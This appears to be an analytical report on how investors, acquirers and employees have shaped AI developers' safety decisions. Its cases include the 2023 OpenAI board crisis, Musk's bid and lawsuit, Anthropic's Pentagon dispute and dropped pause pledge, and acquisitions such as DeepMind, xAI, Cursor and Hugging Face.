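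Musk may have cared more about stopping OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business than about buying it. Dawn's *Musk-led group makes $97.4bn bid for control of OpenAI* (2025) describes the offer as part of his fight against that change. Two days after the offer, his lawyers told a court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI halted the conversion.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. When the restructuring took effect in October, the nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth roughly $130 billion, a third more than Musk had offered for all its assets.

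The bid probably made a low price harder to defend, but its separate effect on the price is unknown. OpenAI's value was already rising quickly, from $300 billion in a funding round soon after the bid to about $500 billion in October. The attorneys general and the researchers who petitioned them were also pressing OpenAI at the time. Musk's offer equaled 32% of the $300 billion valuation, so the nonprofit eventually received a smaller share of the company than his price implied. But the nonprofit also kept the control he was trying to buy, which makes the two figures hard to compare.

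An outsider can therefore put pressure on a restructuring without completing a purchase, as long as the directors have a legal duty to obtain a fair price. This works mainly when a charity is giving something up. OpenAI's Foundation is no longer trying to give up control, so it could more easily dismiss a similar offer today.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk also asked a court to order much of what a successful bidder could have done directly. In his 2024 lawsuit, he eventually sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

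On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two to sue for unjust enrichment. He said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jurors found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022.

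The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted wrongly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

Musk said he would appeal, and Bloomberg Law noted that the central claims remained untested. He may find it difficult to win because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact and, according to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

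xAI brought a separate case, which accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets by hiring its staff. A judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal anything, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By late July xAI had appealed, and OpenAI had countersued, alleging "unlawful harassment", International Business Times reported. With the companies competing this closely, a victory for Musk in the main case would have helped xAI whether or not it made OpenAI safer.

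### Companies that a buyer can still reach

Smaller laboratories, makers of AI tools and start-ups that are running out of money are much easier to buy than leading developers. Their investors often have a contractual right to make the other owners join a sale and to recover their money before the founders receive anything.

Suppose investors have put $200 million into a start-up with six months of cash left, and a buyer offers $220 million. The investors would get their $200 million back, leaving $20 million for the founders and staff. The founders might prefer to turn down the offer and look for new funding, but the investors have little reason to take that risk.

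Many small companies cannot easily go public instead of selling. The deal lawyer who writes The Legal 500's newsletter advises software companies with modest growth to plan for a sale or a private funding round in 2027, even though Anthropic was able to list. Founders who didn't secure control at the start may also struggle to gain it later. Cloudflare's founders tried to do so seven years after the internet infrastructure company listed, which led to a case in a Delaware court.

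National governments protect some smaller developers from foreign takeovers. A large technology company could afford to buy Mistral, but the French government can review foreign purchases of companies that work on AI. A foreign bidder for DeepSeek would need at least the tacit consent of the Chinese government.

The threat of a takeover is therefore most realistic at companies that are less likely than the leading developers to build a catastrophically dangerous model. Some of these companies still affect safety at other companies. For example, several developers might rely on the same company for tools that test or monitor their models, and one developer could buy that company and stop supplying the others.

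The threat of a takeover may not make these companies more careful either. A start-up that expects to be sold soon has a reason to spend on whatever buyers value most, which will include safety work only if buyers inspect it and would pay less for a careless company.

### Friendly mergers and the loss of funding

Two developers too expensive to buy with cash could still merge by exchanging shares. Amodei rejected a proposal to merge Anthropic with OpenAI in November 2023, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). OpenAI's board had reportedly approached him after it dismissed Altman. If he had accepted, people who had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety might have returned to run it, and the industry would have had one fewer competitor.

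OpenAI's charter allows for something similar. In it, the company promised in 2018 to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival meets this description.

A merger can bring a careful team into a troubled company, but it can't discipline managers who refuse to merge. Any sale of Anthropic would need the support of its board and normally of its founders. Competition authorities might also block a merger between two of the largest developers.

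Funders can withhold money without the managers' consent, so they can put pressure on OpenAI in a way that a hostile bidder can't. But this leaves the same managers in charge, and they choose what to cut. They might train smaller models, which would slow the race, or shorten testing and release products sooner to bring in revenue.

A shortage of money can also weaken the people meant to restrain managers. If OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing its shares at a reasonable price, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the conditions they set in October 2025.

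OpenAI has lost an important funder before. Musk had contributed $38 million by the time he left its board in 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year. OpenAI had avoided Musk's control, but it came to depend on Microsoft.

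## Which way investors and staff have pushed

Microsoft replaced Musk as OpenAI's main source of money, and it gained more rights as it invested more. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the arrangement in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was also a defendant. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft invested $13 billion across 2019, 2021 and 2023. In return it received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits and a say in major decisions that affected those sales. It could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI.

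Those employees could have given Microsoft a closer view of OpenAI's safety work than most investors get. But Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* describes a 2022 email in which he complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion the following year and that it made no sense to spend so much without "control of destiny". In early 2023 he told Altman that "sooner is best" for introducing paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and a couple of weeks later he asked how many people had signed up. These messages show an investor asking for revenue and technical knowledge quickly, though charging for a product the public can already use isn't dangerous in itself.

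### The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power over its board. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled the company that ran the business. Fried and Reiter find that the directors' only obligation appears to have been to pursue the mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity. Every investor had received a notice advising them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

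On the morning of Friday 17 November, the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the board's chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) ran the company. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Everyone except Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman, and they told him on a video call at noon. Brockman resigned in protest.

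The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, which held 49% of the company, learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. It said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and its new leader.

By Saturday 18 November, Microsoft was privately pressing the board to bring Altman back. Thrive, the venture capital firm due to buy shares from OpenAI's employees, campaigned for his return with other investors. Altman and OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated with the directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

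The directors held out through the weekend. On Sunday 19 November they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. It also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff, Piedmont Exedra reported. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting another company or joining Google or xAI.

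On Monday 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever also signed, and said he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The same day, Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to report on the dismissal within 30 days (The Philadelphia Inquirer 2023).

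On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed a new board by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. He proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and asked whether the executives could "live with it". GeekWire published details of the exchange after the 2026 trial made it public. Five days after the dismissal, the directors voted to reinstate Altman without waiting for the report. Three of the four who had dismissed him then gave up their seats.

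### Why the board gave way

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat much easier to believe, because employees could have kept working together at a company that already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. Otherwise, they would have had to find new jobs separately, and many would have ended up at different companies. The nonprofit had no similar resources. Nadella testified that he wasn't aware of it having any full-time employees before March 2026.

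Microsoft and the staff both had a lot of money at stake. According to GeekWire, a memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times as much. Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to Thrive for far more than the shares had been worth a year earlier.

Employees may have signed the letter for the money, but they may also have trusted Altman, feared for their jobs or objected to a decision that nobody had properly explained to them. Their demands were about who should run OpenAI, not how much testing it should do.

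Microsoft's role is also disputed. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Musk's lawyer called the company instrumental in Altman's return, while Nadella denied demanding it and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Even if Nadella never explicitly demanded it, his job offer meant the directors would probably lose most of their staff if they didn't reinstate Altman.

### Whether investors overrode a safety decision

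The day after the board gave way, Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won" and expected OpenAI to move further from its "safety-first roots". This reading has some support. Press reports at the time, which Fried and Reiter cite, said the directors worried that Altman was turning research into products too quickly. He had also reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

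Microsoft's part in choosing the new board is further evidence of this. WIRED reports that Microsoft executives discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. Nadella acknowledged objecting to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up". Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom he had suggested, joined the board in March 2024. Nadella told the court that the board could have ignored his advice and that Altman had started the discussions.

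On the opposing reading, investors and staff corrected a poor decision that the directors had failed to explain. The board's announcement didn't name a model or release that the directors wanted to stop. Nadella testified that he tried to find out what Altman had done wrong and never got a clear answer. Sutskever, who had helped gather the evidence against Altman, told the court that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. He reversed his vote because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI. An investor with no interest in weakening safety might have objected to how the board acted.

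Testimony about the directors' motives suggests that their distrust of Altman was closely connected to their concern about safety. At the other directors' request, Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment not conducive to developing safe AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Toner and McCauley also raised concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Murati describes him telling one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive the board. The jury did not have to decide between these accounts because it found that Musk had sued too late.

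Directors can't supervise safety if the information they receive is unreliable. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. If they often learned of important decisions this way, Altman's candour was a safety issue even though they had not identified a particular dangerous model. An ordinary board might also have dismissed a chief executive for withholding information from it.

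Investors most likely didn't know whether the board had a good safety reason for dismissing Altman when they pushed for his return. Microsoft asked for an explanation, didn't get a satisfactory one and offered to hire the staff anyway. An investor who cared a lot about safety could have waited a month for Shear's investigator. But the directors had made waiting harder by refusing to explain themselves, and OpenAI might have lost many of its staff in that month.

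### What changed at OpenAI afterwards

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, which soon disbanded the Superalignment team he had led with Jan Leike. The team had been studying how to keep far more powerful AI systems under control, and Sutskever testified that this work was OpenAI's most important for the long term. Leike went to Anthropic. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

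The crisis had removed the directors who seemed most likely to object to such a change, but it is less clear that the crisis caused the change. Six months passed between the two events, and OpenAI might have moved people and computing power towards its products anyway. Replacing the directors also did not end all caution at OpenAI, which later gave Kolter, an AI researcher, a seat on the nonprofit's board and in September 2026 held back a model that had done badly in safety tests.

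Leike's departure also shows why resigning puts little pressure on a company when only a few people do it. About 700 employees reversed the board's decision within days because OpenAI could not have kept operating without them. It could continue without its safety researchers, at least in the short term, so their resignations were much less able to change its priorities. A rival that hires them may become more careful, but the company they leave loses some of the people best able to notice its mistakes.

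### SoftBank's condition for investing in OpenAI

SoftBank made $10 billion of its $30 billion offer conditional on OpenAI removing the cap on investors' profits. Under the original structure, any profit above a set multiple of an investor's money went to the nonprofit, so SoftBank was asking for a larger claim on profits that might otherwise have gone there.

OpenAI met this condition when it restructured in October 2025, which also benefited other investors. GeekWire reports that the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Piedmont Exedra reports that the restructuring also gave Microsoft rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Microsoft's first agreements had excluded that technology.

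Investors gained a larger claim on the profits, but the nonprofit kept its power to choose the company's directors, and the attorneys general added conditions on safety. Fried and Reiter argue that the new structure largely reproduces the one OpenAI adopted in 2019, so its directors could clash with investors again.

It's hard to say how much SoftBank influenced this, since OpenAI had already announced plans to restructure so that it could raise more money. SoftBank's offer added a $10 billion incentive to carry out part of the plan.

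The condition dealt only with how OpenAI would divide its profits, but it could still affect safety by making investors more willing to gamble. Suppose an investor's stake has reached a cap of $10 billion, and a risky release has an even chance of making it worth $25 billion or nothing. With the cap, the investor would receive an average of $5 billion by taking the risk, and so prefers to keep the $10 billion. Without the cap, the average rises to $12.5 billion, so an investor who cares only about average returns will support the release.

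The cap makes no difference if the investment never grows large enough to reach it. Weiss's objection that a cap weakens investors' interest in the company's long-run value still applies. Removing the cap therefore made OpenAI's investors more interested in both safe and risky growth, so the overall effect on their attitude to safety is uncertain.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's investors faced a different situation in early 2026, when the Pentagon, a large customer, demanded that the company remove some of its safeguards. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says that from September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop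 every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported the threat to end the relationship. An official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because competing models were "just behind" in specialised government work. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion. Amodei refused a day before the deadline. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, quote him saying that the company could not "in good conscience accede".

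On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Goldman reports that Amodei dismissed OpenAI's account as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

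Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of its annual revenue. The designation was a much greater danger because Hegseth claimed it would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over contractors' other work. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) put the company's revenue at an annual rate of about $19 billion. About 80% of that, or roughly $15 billion, came from business customers, though not all of them were government contractors.

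### What Anthropic's investors wanted

Seven people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that investors supported Anthropic but wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon, mainly to avoid a ban that would cover all Pentagon contractors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted the company's executives. Other investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

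Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, which one person briefed on the matter called "an ego and diplomacy problem". They wanted him to be more diplomatic, but Reuters does not report that investors asked him to give up either of the two limits. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, because the Pentagon was insisting that he give up both.

Amazon gave Anthropic little public support. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the matter came up in a meeting with Hegseth. But investors' silence is poor evidence of what they wanted, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked its backers to stay quiet, and another feared that speaking up would make the conflict worse. An industry group whose members include Amazon and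 Nvidia did write to the Pentagon to express concern about the designation.

For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) interviewed five investors in the company and one who had recently sold, and their views differed. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the business, and said that Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not help. The six represented a small part of a group of about 270 investors, and Amazon's view mattered far more than theirs.

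Investors also had less leverage than they'd had at OpenAI. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so it wouldn't need more money from them soon. Amazon could have put pressure on Anthropic as a supplier of chips and computing capacity, but neither Reuters nor Albergotti reports that Amazon threatened to.

Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating a core group of staff and consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, though demand for its coding tools may explain much of the increase. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that worker groups at other technology companies cited Anthropic's stand in an open letter asking their employers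 to reveal more about the companies' work for government agencies.

Anthropic had recruited many of its staff by promising to be careful, so breaking that promise would have made it harder to keep them. Staff therefore helped protect a safeguard in this case without having to threaten a mass resignation. A developer that had not recruited this way would face less of this pressure from its staff.

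### How the dispute ended

The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts have treated them differently. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's broader measures. In August, she ruled that the designation she was reviewing was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the company won four of its five claims.

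In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought that because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on it might fail to act when needed. The dissenting judge objected that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

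In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The company has kept its two limits so far and has lost the Pentagon's business as a result.

In this dispute, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for its safeguards, while Anthropic's investors mostly tried to limit the damage. The dispute shows that a developer can resist such pressure when its business with other customers is growing quickly. Anthropic might have found the demand much harder to refuse if the Pentagon had supplied half of its revenue, or if the company had been about to run out of money.

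### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened a different safety commitment during the same weeks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the company could not make a new model adequately safe. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic no longer promised to do so unilaterally.

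Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason. Goldman also attributes the change to competitive pressure and mentions no request from investors.

The timing gives some reason to suspect that investors influenced the change. Anthropic completed its $30 billion funding round that month, and investors widely expected it to go public soon. A promise to stop developing new models could have worried people who were paying for rapid growth. Investors could also have influenced the change without asking for it, because Anthropic's leaders knew that falling behind would make it harder to raise money.

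Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and put a large part of its business at risk. This is evidence that its leaders were not giving way to investors on safety in general, since they would probably have looked for a compromise if they had been. But Anthropic could lose the Pentagon contract and keep growing, while a long pause might have allowed competitors to overtake it. Investors could therefore tolerate losing the contract and still object strongly to a pause.

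Kaplan's explanation is also hard to distinguish from one based on investor pressure, because Anthropic's leaders and its investors would both want to avoid losing to a rival. The best evidence would be private messages between Anthropic and its investors. Musk's lawsuit exposed such messages between OpenAI and Microsoft, but no trial has done the same for Anthropic.

Anthropic was still cautious about releases after dropping the pledge, and restricted Mythos Preview less than two months later. But a pledge can make caution easier to defend. Investors who buy shares in a company that has promised to pause under certain conditions have little reason to complain when it does. Without the promise, managers have to justify each pause at the time, which is when investors stand to lose the most from it.

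### Whether investors have asked for more caution

The reporting on these episodes documents no case of an investor privately asking a developer to delay a model, test it for longer or add a safeguard. Musk made demands of OpenAI as a funder in 2017 and 2018, but Sutskever testified that Musk wanted control and a majority of the economic interests. Microsoft sought technology and revenue, and SoftBank sought a larger claim on profits. At listed companies, some shareholders have publicly asked for more caution through proposals at annual meetings.

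The closest private examples come from Anthropic. Hable and another investor, Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital, publicly supported the company's limits on military use. A third told Mathews about a dinner in 2023 at which Amodei became visibly distressed while discussing the risks of AI. That investor believed language models would never succeed unless people could trust them, which is close to the argument that safety is good for business. But all three were supporting restrictions or concerns that Anthropic already had, rather than asking it to go further.

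Investors may still have asked for caution in private. If an investor asks for another month of testing and the company agrees, nobody has much reason to tell a reporter. Disputes are more likely to become public, so news coverage will tend to overrepresent cases in which investors and safety-minded managers disagreed.

The trial record is harder to explain this way. Microsoft was defending itself against the claim that it had helped OpenAI abandon its mission, so its lawyers had a strong reason to present any request it had made for more safety work. Nadella testified for two and a half hours, and the press accounts of his testimony mention no such request.

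## What happens to safety work when a developer or its staff are bought

A buyer can replace a developer's managers, rewrite its safety policy and choose which teams to keep, so it can change the developer far more than Microsoft could change OpenAI as an investor. Comparing the developer's policies, safety staff, published tests and releases before and after the sale can show what changed. It is much harder to tell whether the buyer caused the change, because competition, regulation and the technology usually change at the same time.

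### DeepMind after Google bought it

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders were already worried about the dangers of powerful AI, and they reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed, but it never said publicly who sat on the board or what the board decided, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever stopped anything.

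For several years DeepMind's founders tried to win back some independence from Google. They wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist, since it lost £477 million in 2019 and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could take Unilever to court over the terms of the company's sale, but DeepMind's founders seem to have had no comparable right, so their main threat was to resign.

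A decision by Google ended one outside check on DeepMind. In 2016 DeepMind appointed independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, which gave DeepMind access to patients' records. In November 2018 Google announced that it would move the team doing most of this work into its own health division, and the review panel closed as a result. The panel dealt with hospital data and not with dangerous models.

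Other changes after Google bought DeepMind supported safety work. DeepMind used Google's money to build up its technical safety team, and in May 2024 it published a Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out dangerous abilities to test for and the precautions they would require. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise the money elsewhere and might have come to depend on a partner as heavily as OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

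Google became less patient after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its work. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model card, which summarises the model's tests. These events came nine and eleven years after Google bought DeepMind, so rivalry with OpenAI probably explains them better than the change of owner. But Google, not DeepMind's founders, had the final say over how to respond.

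### xAI before and after its merger with SpaceX

xAI's safety work appears to have collapsed when the company became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, quotes a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. The former employee said that the company had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. The organisation chart that Musk published after the merger did not mention a safety team.

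The merger is hard to blame because the reported problems predate it. Field's two anonymous sources had left before the reorganisation, so they were describing xAI as it was earlier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card only the following month. A former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, also before the merger, after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety. He was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

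The merger may still have made matters worse. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure about a week later (Fortune, 2026). His farewell post thanked Musk, so it isn't evidence that he left over safety. By mid-March, nine of Musk's 11 co-founders at xAI had left, according to a later count by Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk told the remaining staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". Money may also have contributed to the departures. xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares, and Field suggests that this gave employees more freedom to start their own companies.

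Musk ran both companies before and after the merger, so there was no new owner who might have wanted different standards. xAI is therefore a poor guide to what an independent buyer would do.

### When a buyer takes over a tool that its rivals use

SpaceX next bought Anysphere, a company that relied on xAI's competitors. Anysphere's popular programming tool, Cursor, let customers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to pay $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia (2026).

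On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor was sold to a new owner. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also cited its responsibility for how customers used its forthcoming model, Astra.

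On this account, OpenAI was a supplier penalising a buyer it considered careless. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the decision as a competitive move that strengthened OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex. Both explanations could be true. Developers could still have used some OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the cutoff would have hurt SpaceX more than Cursor's users.

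OpenAI never carried out the threat. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, and has stronger protections on how people use the models and their outputs. Neither company has published the details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a suggestion that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, but says this is unconfirmed. OpenAI may have obtained real safeguards by using its right to cancel, or it may have dropped a safety objection for commercial reasons.

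Anthropic had been more open about its motives in a similar case. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another programming tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to its Claude models. Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could affect far more developers. People download millions of models and datasets from Hugging Face's platform, so its rules help determine which models are easy to find, including those with their safeguards removed. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Hugging Face's investors about $11.9 billion, plus up to about $1 billion in shares to keep its employees. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged to keep the platform open to models and computing systems from across the industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest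 In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

Huang's pledge protects Nvidia's competitors, but it doesn't cover how Nvidia would deal with dangerous models. Huang rejects Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down, and his company sells fewer chips when developers build fewer models, as UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* points out. It is too early to compare Hugging Face's conduct before and after the sale. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

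### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its founders and leading researchers. The start-up keeps its name, products and remaining staff, and is usually still free to offer its technology to others.

Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, which ran a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Several figures for later deals come from press reports.

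| Deal | Payment | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | The founders and 70 employees | The Pi chatbot and a business selling AI to companies |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not announced | The founders and about 66% of employees | Software that carries out office tasks |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and some researchers | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
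| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | About $15 billion, including a 49% stake | The chief executive and some employees | A business preparing training data |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Two founders and some researchers | The programming tool, which the start-up Cognition soon bought |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | The chief executive and other leaders | A cloud computing service |

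When a company licenses a start-up's technology instead of buying the start-up, the start-up normally remains responsible for the products it has already released. This can leave people harmed by those products worse off than an outright purchase would, because the licensing company has much less reason to care about the old products and no direct control over them. A buyer would lose money if the start-up had to pay damages, and could order it to fix a dangerous product.

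Suppose a start-up receives a $600 million licence fee and pays all but $20 million of it to its investors. People harmed by its old product then win $200 million in damages. Unless a court makes the investors return some of the money, the start-up can pay only a tenth of what it owes. In Shavell's model, companies with few assets spend less on preventing accidents, so the start-up is also more likely to be careless from then on.

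A court took up the question of responsibility after Google's deal with Character.AI, whose customers talk to invented characters. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, rejoined Google in August 2024. Two months later, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, both founders and Google. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims against Google, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with several families. The settlement left open whether a company that licenses a start-up's technology can be liable for the start-up's earlier products.

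Character.AI became more careful after its founders left. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits and pressure from regulators probably explain this better than the change of leadership.

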